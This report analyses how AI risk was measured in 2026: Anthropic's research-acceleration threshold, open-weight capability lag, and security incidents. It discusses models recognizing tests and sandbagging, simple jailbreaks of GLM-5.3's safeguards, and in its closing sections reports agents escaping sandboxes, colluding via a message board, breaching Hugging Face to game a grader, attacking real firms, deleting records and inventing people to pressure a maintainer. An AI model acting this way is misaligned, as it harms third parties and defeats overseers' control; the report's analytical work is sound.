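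OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed dates keep the baseline from rising as AI spreads. If evaluators compared each model with whatever was already on the market, every release might add only a little help, and the total could become dangerous without any one model crossing a threshold.

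Anthropic has no cyberattack threshold, so even a large jump in hacking ability would not by itself count as a crossing. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls it odd to leave cyber risk out of the core threats. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks that in practice a company has to deal with them. An analyst therefore has to look for hacking ability in test scores and incidents instead.

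Developers can also change their thresholds while models improve. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says it made the change to track the danger more closely, and the new wording may well do that. But an analyst who recorded only whether the models met the threshold would see no change, even though they might have met the old one. Analysts should therefore record the threshold's wording along with the result, and apply old definitions to new models for as long as they can.

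### Why double speed means an 81-fold scale-up

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is its most quantitative and the hardest to apply. Anthropic can reach it without replacing its researchers if the pace of AI progress doubles and AI doing the research is likely part of the reason.

The arithmetic uses effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. If progress is twice as fast, one year brings two normal years' growth, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. At *m* times the normal pace, effective compute grows by a factor of 9<sup>*m*</sup> in a year.

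If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. So AI has to triple the pace of algorithmic research to double the pace of progress overall. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reaches a similar figure of roughly 2.5 to 3, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

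Researchers would have to speed up even more, because they also need computing power to run experiments. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter about equally, so that

pace of discovery ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments).

With the same computing power, doubling the pace of discovery takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers would now need to work ten times as fast, with a wide margin of error.

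Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold, which fits this estimate but is weak evidence for it. METR's May 2026 review found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because it relied on a staff survey. METR criticized the survey's sample size and framing, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

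Anthropic also sets conditions beyond a doubled pace of progress. It compares current progress both with what it would have expected without significant help from AI and with the fastest progress it observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still faster progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

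Because of that choice, a company could depend almost entirely on AI researchers without crossing this threshold. This could happen if good ideas became scarcer just as AI took over more of the research, so that the company's pace stayed level. The company would then be much more exposed to sabotage or mistakes by its models. Anthropic has another threshold for models that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage, so anyone studying a company's dependence on AI should check that one too.

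### How fast Anthropic was moving in 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two, though SiliconANGLE noted that the company was less confident of this than before. METR then examined the private version of the report and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's private figures, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

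METR's broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best outside evidence on the pace of research inside an AI company. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

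METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and a normal year is the ninefold one in Anthropic's example, the estimates translate as follows:

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace | Effective scale-up in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 | 22-fold |
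| METR, low end of the 95% interval | 1.5 | 27-fold |
| METR, central estimate | 1.9 | 65-fold |
| Implied by Anthropic's private August figures | 1.97 | 76-fold |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 81-fold |
| METR, high end of the 95% interval | 2.8 | 470-fold |

The gap between 1.9 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. The lower figure for all developers might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. If the 80% figure is right, other factors alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.2 times the old one on the central estimate.

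The result also depends on which models an evaluator can see. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at released models could have seen a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived and otherwise no change in pace. Released models therefore lag behind progress inside a company.

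Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment for much of the case. That judgment deserves considerable weight because METR took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed how much its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

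On November 9, 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. It said the model had probably not met the AI research threshold. But the next day, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, the company said it had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card covered a single model, while the filing relied on Anthropic's expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. The threshold allows for this because it counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

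Expectations have an advantage over scores because a new model's scores can reveal a faster trend only after the research behind that model is finished. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had failed to recognize a significant acceleration until after it happened. But Anthropic did not say which future models its forecast covered or how much acceleration it expected, so nobody outside the company can check it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, went further than Anthropic's system card and read METR's findings as showing that the threshold had already been crossed.

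The evidence strongly suggests that Anthropic's progress accelerated during 2026, and moderately supports a pace close to double the earlier one. It does not show whether the company was above or below the threshold in any particular month.

### Tests that models outgrow

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR researchers, introduced the time horizon, the best-known attempt to express an AI model's ability in human terms. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and estimated how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* applies the method to more than a hundred software tasks and also gives an 80% horizon,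 which is shorter because it requires more reliability.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) describes how quickly evaluators were running out of tasks hard enough to measure new models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because evaluators need plenty of tasks that a model fails to locate the point where it fails half the time, and there were few long tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do. For many of the long tasks, the human completion times were also estimated rather than measured.

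The results therefore began to depend more on choices in the analysis. METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, while earlier models' horizons changed less. The trend was still informative, since even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 was slightly above the central estimate for its predecessor. But a company could not have learned from this test whether a model could work alone for a day or a week.

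A saturated test can also be falsely reassuring. The Next Web reported in its account of the August risk report that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer registered gains in capability. Those scores would level off even if the models kept improving as fast as before, so flat scores on a saturated benchmark are no evidence that progress has slowed.

Evaluators have responded by using fewer, harder tasks. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) spent ten business days testing it on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It was not checking compliance with Anthropic's thresholds. Results from only five tasks also depend heavily on which tasks the evaluators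 chose.

Another possible remedy is to score models against people instead of a maximum number of correct answers. Evaluators could give a model and human experts the same research question and computing power, and compare how much each learns from the experiments they choose.

Skill at choosing experiments matters for Cotra's estimate, which holds computing power for experiments fixed. If AI made each experiment twice as informative, tripling the pace of discovery would take 4.5 times as much labor instead of nine. Doubling overall progress would then be easier than her calculation implies.

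It is easier to measure how much work AI does than what that work achieves. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). A rising share would be a useful early sign of automation, but weak evidence of how fast research is progressing. A company could hand a quarter of its projects to AI and progress almost no faster if people still had to wait for the same experiments to finish.

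### Models that recognize a test

Evaluations rely on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 raised the same concern about tests of the model's alignment.

A model's awareness that it is being tested makes improved results hard to interpret. Suppose a new model attacks simulated targets less often than its predecessor did, but more often writes that the situation is a test. The lower attack rate could mean that the model is better behaved or that it is better at noticing tests.

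Evaluators can try to separate these explanations by telling the model that its targets are real. If it still rarely attacks, better behavior becomes the more likely explanation, unless the model does not believe the evaluators. They can also compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it does not, though it may suspect a test without saying so.

The direction of the error depends on what evaluators are measuring. In a test of behavior, a model that recognizes it is being tested may act more carefully than it would in real use. In a test of dangerous ability, it could deliberately do badly, which is called sandbagging. Sandbagging undermines the main use of capability tests, because a failed test is reassuring only if a capable model would have passed. Successful sandbagging would also leave little evidence.

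Anthropic warns in its policy that by the time AI can automate research, AI systems may also be producing much of the analysis behind risk assessments. Evaluators would then have to consider whether the models had manipulated the evidence.

### Which constraint a reading points to

If a good test fails to find a dangerous capability, extra safeguards against that capability have little value for now, and something else is probably the binding constraint. If a model clearly crosses a threshold and the matching safeguards are not ready, the missing safeguard indicates which constraint binds. For example, when a model could help novices make biological weapons, filters that are easy to get around suggest that the constraint is safety progress, while weights that an attacker could steal suggest that it is developer security.

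Sometimes a safeguard exists but nobody is using it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, ahead of schedule, the company met its goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounties combined. Yet The Next Web reported that the company had run 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. This is also a weakness in safety progress, which includes deploying models without enabling misuse, but better filters would not have fixed it.

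Holding back a model can make up for some missing safeguards. Anthropic said in August that it did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, but that it was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Keeping a model internal prevents the public from misusing it, but does much less to reduce the risk that the model sabotages the company's own research. Anthropic had just raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low".

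Saturated tests, wide confidence intervals and models that recognize tests are evidence that risk evaluation is the binding constraint, but that uncertainty isn't enough to establish it, because a better measurement improves the outcome only if it could change what someone does. If a company would add safeguards at a factor of 2 and its best estimate is 1.9, more precision could be very valuable. If it would do the same thing at 1.5 and at 2.5, a better estimate has almost no value.

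Once Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met, the safeguards planned for that threshold therefore became more important than the exact multiple. These safeguards include ambitious research on security and a system for logging all critical AI development and searching the logs for threats. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to withstand well-funded attackers, roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND, but does not commit to reaching that level alone. These gaps suggest that developer security and safety progress are the binding constraints.

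Risk evaluation still matters, however, because the planned safeguards also include systematic assessments of whether Claude is aligned, and these depend on tests that Claude may recognize. A reliable way to observe how models behave when they do not suspect a test would make both the assessments and the decisions based on them more trustworthy, while more precise estimates of the pace of research would not address this problem.

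## Measuring how fast frontier-level weights spread

A capability evaluation measures what one model can do, but the danger to the public also depends on who else has a model that capable. A company's misuse filters check only the requests sent to its own servers. An attacker who has the weights of a similarly capable model can run it without those filters, so they protect the public only while nobody can get such weights.

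An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who releases such a model can no longer monitor everyone's use, ban users or withdraw the model. Before release, the developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo this training easily. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of undoing it at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

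Attackers may not need to alter the weights. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an earlier Z.ai model on requests for help with hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build exploits, which are working attacks that use a software flaw.

### Open release, theft and distillation

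Capability can spread through open release, when a developer publishes the weights of a model it trained. This is the easiest route to track because each release has a public date and anyone can test the model.

An attacker who steals a frontier model's weights doesn't have to wait for another developer to catch up, and the public may never find out. Theft can therefore make a restricted model's head start much shorter than the open-weight lag suggests.

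Distillation is training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends many prompts to a company's stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to make those answers more likely. The new model can gain some of the stronger model's skills without the company's filters, and nobody has to steal any weights. The company can look for suspicious bulk use or limit access.

It is unclear how much distillation contributes. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from the newsletter Interconnects, says distillation somewhat helps open models keep pace on key benchmarks, but not necessarily substantially. Distillation requires the stronger model's outputs, so restricting access to a model makes it harder to distill. But rivals can still learn from other strong models sold to the public.

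Developer security matters most for theft. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers that a company should be able to stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
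| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state cyber agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that companies could not yet reach the fifth level and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Developers publish little about where they stand. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated state attackers, which roughly matches the third level. Outsiders can't easily check whether the company met this goal. A successful thief would have good reason to stay quiet, so the absence of a reported theft is weak evidence that the weights are safe.

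### How researchers measure the lag

One method is to match scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, states the rule clearly. If an open model released on date *D* scores *S*, and *T* is the earliest date on which a closed model scored at least *S*, then

lag = *D* − *T*.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 51 on one such index, matching GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures only how long ago a closed model reached GLM-5.2's score, and open models could take longer than that to reach the current frontier if closed models have just made a large jump.

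The research group Epoch AI uses its own capabilities index to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. The estimates in its *Open-weight models* put the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A second method is to pick a score on one benchmark and record when the first closed model and the first open model reach it. *How far behind are open models?* applies this to 17 benchmarks with about 110 data points. Open models lagged by roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can tune their models to public tests or accidentally include the answers in the training data. The private figure is probably the better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar problems.

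This method can underestimate the lag because it leaves out levels that open models haven't reached. Suppose closed models reach three levels in January, February and March. Open models match the first two after four months each, but by December they still haven't matched the third. The average completed lag is four months, even though the third lag is already nine months and still growing. An analyst should report unfinished lags alongside the average.

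Governments also run their own evaluations. CAISI downloads Chinese open models and runs them on its own servers. It combines the results using item response theory, a statistical method that places models and tasks on one scale. If *c* is a model's capability and *d* is a task's difficulty, then

odds of success = 10<sup>(*c* − *d*)/400</sup>.

A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. A model 400 points stronger has about a 91% chance. CAISI can then compare an open model with the trend among American models even when they didn't all take exactly the same tests.

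In spring 2026, CAISI found in its own evaluations that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the model did worse in CAISI's private testing than DeepSeek's own report suggested. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test with non-public tasks.

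The main estimates are:

| Source and date | Open models tested | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading open models | General | About 3 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading open models | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
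| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI's two figures for GLM-5.2's lag come from comparing the model's release date with those of the closed models it resembled. Taken together, the estimates support a lag of roughly four to eight months. They don't show a clear trend, because they use different tests and models. AISI's figures are better for judging direction, since it ran similar tests in both years. It found that the hacking lag, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since narrowed.

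### Why dangerous skills can spread faster or slower

General indices average over mathematics, science, coding and other subjects, so an open model can be close behind on the index but far behind on a dangerous skill, or the reverse. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking. Developers can focus on one area, and some skills develop as a by-product of training in others. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, and its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behavior.

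Hacking involves several skills, and Epoch AI stresses that finding a flaw is different from building an exploit for it. By July 2026, GLM-5.2 was roughly level with Mythos Preview at detecting vulnerabilities, according to Sivesind (2026) in *Alert*. But CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% and Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine.

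Partial credit can also hide whether a model can complete the step that matters most to an attacker. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, scored 32% on ExploitBench. That average score made K3 look partway to the frontier, but K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most severe outcome. The best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

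AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks but nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. Long attacks also require sustaining a plan as well as hacking skill, and AISI can't tell which the model lacked when it stalled.

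A diagnosis should use the lag for the skill in question. The lag figures for hacking, for example, don't measure how quickly the ability to help make a biological weapon would spread.

### An eight-month lag and defenders who need twelve

Suppose a closed model crosses a hacking threshold in April, and the company gives only trusted defenders access. If the lag is eight months, a downloadable equivalent arrives in December. If defenders need twelve months to find and fix the flaws that such a model can exploit, they finish the following April. Attackers then have four months in which they can use the capability against systems that aren't ready:

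months uncovered = the larger of 0 and (months defenders need − months until an unrestricted equivalent exists).

| Case | Unrestricted equivalent arrives | Defenders finish | Months uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release after eight months | December | April | 4 |
| Thieves take the weights after two months | June | April | 10 |
| Open release after eight months, faster defenders | December | October | 0 |

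In the first case, shortening the defenders' work by a month or lengthening the lag by a month would remove one uncovered month. But lengthening the lag would require restraint from every developer that could publish an equivalent, which the first company can't arrange alone. Without that restraint, societal resilience is the binding constraint.

In the second case, preventing the theft would remove six uncovered months, so developer security is the better place to start. Once thieves can no longer get the weights before December, further security improvements won't shorten the remaining four months. This is another weakest-link problem, because the earliest route determines how long defenders have.

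The calculation should also allow for uncertainty in the lag. If the lag is between four and eight months, the first case leaves four to eight months uncovered. Defenders' time starts when they get access to the model, so if a company waits two months before sharing it, defenders lose two months of their head start.

### How much time the Mythos restriction bought

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview provides a real test. On April 7, 2026, the company limited the model to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). Members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organizations, and Anthropic paid for up to $100 million of their use. They were to find and patch flaws before a similar model became widely available. Anthropic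 was especially worried by the model's ability to build exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another closed model, caught up with Mythos Preview on some tests within weeks. On AISI's hardest set of short hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, Digital Today reported. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But it was still behind at building exploits, scoring 40.7% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests.

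Open models followed in stages. By mid-June, about two months after the restriction began, GLM-5.2 was similar to Mythos Preview at finding flaws. In July, Kimi K3 completed the simulated company attack in one of ten attempts, though it built no complete exploits.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. It held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights became available for download on August 28, as KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) records, less than five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

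A month later, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the two models on ExploitBench in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be chance. On a second set of 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. The researchers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models.

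Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that open rivals are less safe, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable for an open model. The security firm Irregular reported that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

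Epoch AI's broader hacking index shows a longer, less alarming lag. It places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview appeared. So by late August an open model had nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but perhaps not at hacking as a whole. The shorter lag of almost five months is more relevant because exploit-building was a main reason for restricting Mythos Preview.

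The restriction didn't produce all of that time. Even if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone with strong filters, attackers who wanted an unfiltered equivalent might have had to wait until August. Limiting access added protection against people who could get around the filters and rivals who might have distilled the model. Nobody knows how much sooner an open equivalent would have arrived without the restriction.

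Defenders used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But users aren't protected until the fixes reach them. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay in Firefox. The browser's developers had published fixes in its source code before shipping them in an update, and the fixes pointed to the flaws. For six releases, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the user, for roughly $1,000 each.

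This is good evidence that societal resilience was still limiting the outcome after the head start ended. It also suggests that the delivery of updates needed work. Shipping updates faster would shorten the period in which attackers can exploit flaws whose published fixes haven't reached users, while another month of searching for flaws would do little about that problem.

### The dispute over open weights

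Supporters of open weights argue that defenders need capable models that no company can take away or restrict. During an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, engineers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, tried to investigate the break-in with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI's misuse safeguards blocked them, so they turned to a Chinese open model, according to Defense One's *July's breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized*. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* identifies the model as GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

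Open models have other advantages for defenders. A hospital or bank can run one without sending private data to an outside company. It may also cost much less, though low prices help attackers too. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was less capable.

Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls Delangue's claim overstated. He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Publishing a model gives both sides the same tool at once, which favors the side that can use it sooner.

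The Hugging Face case is strong evidence that misuse filters can obstruct defenders in an emergency, but weaker evidence for releasing dangerous capabilities to everyone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic let registered organizations use their most capable hacking models. A program that could approve a victim within minutes would have met the same need. But under such a program, a company's rivals and foreign governments would decide who counts as a defender, and some organizations will reasonably prefer a model they control.

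The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues instead that the predicted harm has mostly not appeared. He had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, since little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. Lambert (2026) largely stood by this on October 30 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, although a run of serious software flaws that month had made him nervous. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, for instance, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

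Lambert's evidence counts against the most extreme warnings. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster". But he was talking about a model that nobody had yet used to fix the world's software, and GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent almost five months doing so. The lack of a disaster after August could mean that the danger was exaggerated, or that the defenders' head start prevented one. Two months is also a short time for attackers to adopt a new tool and for victims to discover and report the damage.

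In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organizations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads this as an admission that nobody can any longer keep offensive AI out of malicious hands. That is probably true of the abilities GLM-5.3 already has, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies, but developers can still delay the release of the next dangerous capability. Z.ai's two-week delay shows that even a company committed to open weights will sometimes wait, but two weeks is too short if defenders need months.

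## Reading security incidents and near misses

Security incidents show which protections fail in practice, while capability tests and downloadable weights show what could go wrong. In a near miss, protections also fail, but luck or one remaining barrier prevents serious harm. METR (2026) counted two near misses of its own that year. In March, outsiders stole a key and ran up a large bill on public AI models, and in May, outsiders tried and failed to reach METR's internal data. METR believes neither attack exposed sensitive information, but it increased its spending on security.

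One incident can prove that a kind of failure is possible, and a good investigation can trace its causes, but a single incident can't show how common the failure is. Analysts can also rarely identify the binding constraint from one incident, because serious harm usually requires several protections to fail together, and any one of them would have prevented it had it worked. To choose between them, an analyst has to ask which repair would also stop other incidents and what resources each repair would require.

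### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking tasks. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of steps without supervision. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, broke into Hugging Face's servers, and obtained some private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this.

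METR and Redwood Research studied the records for July 7 to 13. They found 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of those agents joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. A June alert did not stop the evaluation either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On July 5 the security team responded to an outage the agents had caused, but those leading the response did not know about the message board, and testing resumed. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI traced it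 to its own agents on July 20.

OpenAI blamed both the models' behavior and gaps in its own monitoring and escalation. The agents looked for ways to cheat, adopted goals from one another and rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that one of the research model's training runs had reinforced attempts to probe the surrounding systems.

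METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents already had the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. OpenAI's own scorer didn't check whether answers looked legitimate, so the agents gained nothing. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the motive for the attack, which was to satisfy a grader.

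### Claude's intrusions and the AISI test

After OpenAI's announcement on July 21, Anthropic searched its own records. On July 30 it reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organizations. In August it found a fourth case, from January. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

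In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's and deleted some of the company's records.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that the internet it saw was simulated. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the target was real, the model's actions barely changed until the evidence became unambiguous.

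Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not warned of misalignment this severe. The audits had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. This is direct evidence of weak risk evaluation, because the audits were supposed to find such behavior before release. The evaluation of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had a similar gap. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, that model's most concerning behavior appeared only in monitored internal use, after a 24-hour review had cleared it for that use.

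The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident between July 25 and 28. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

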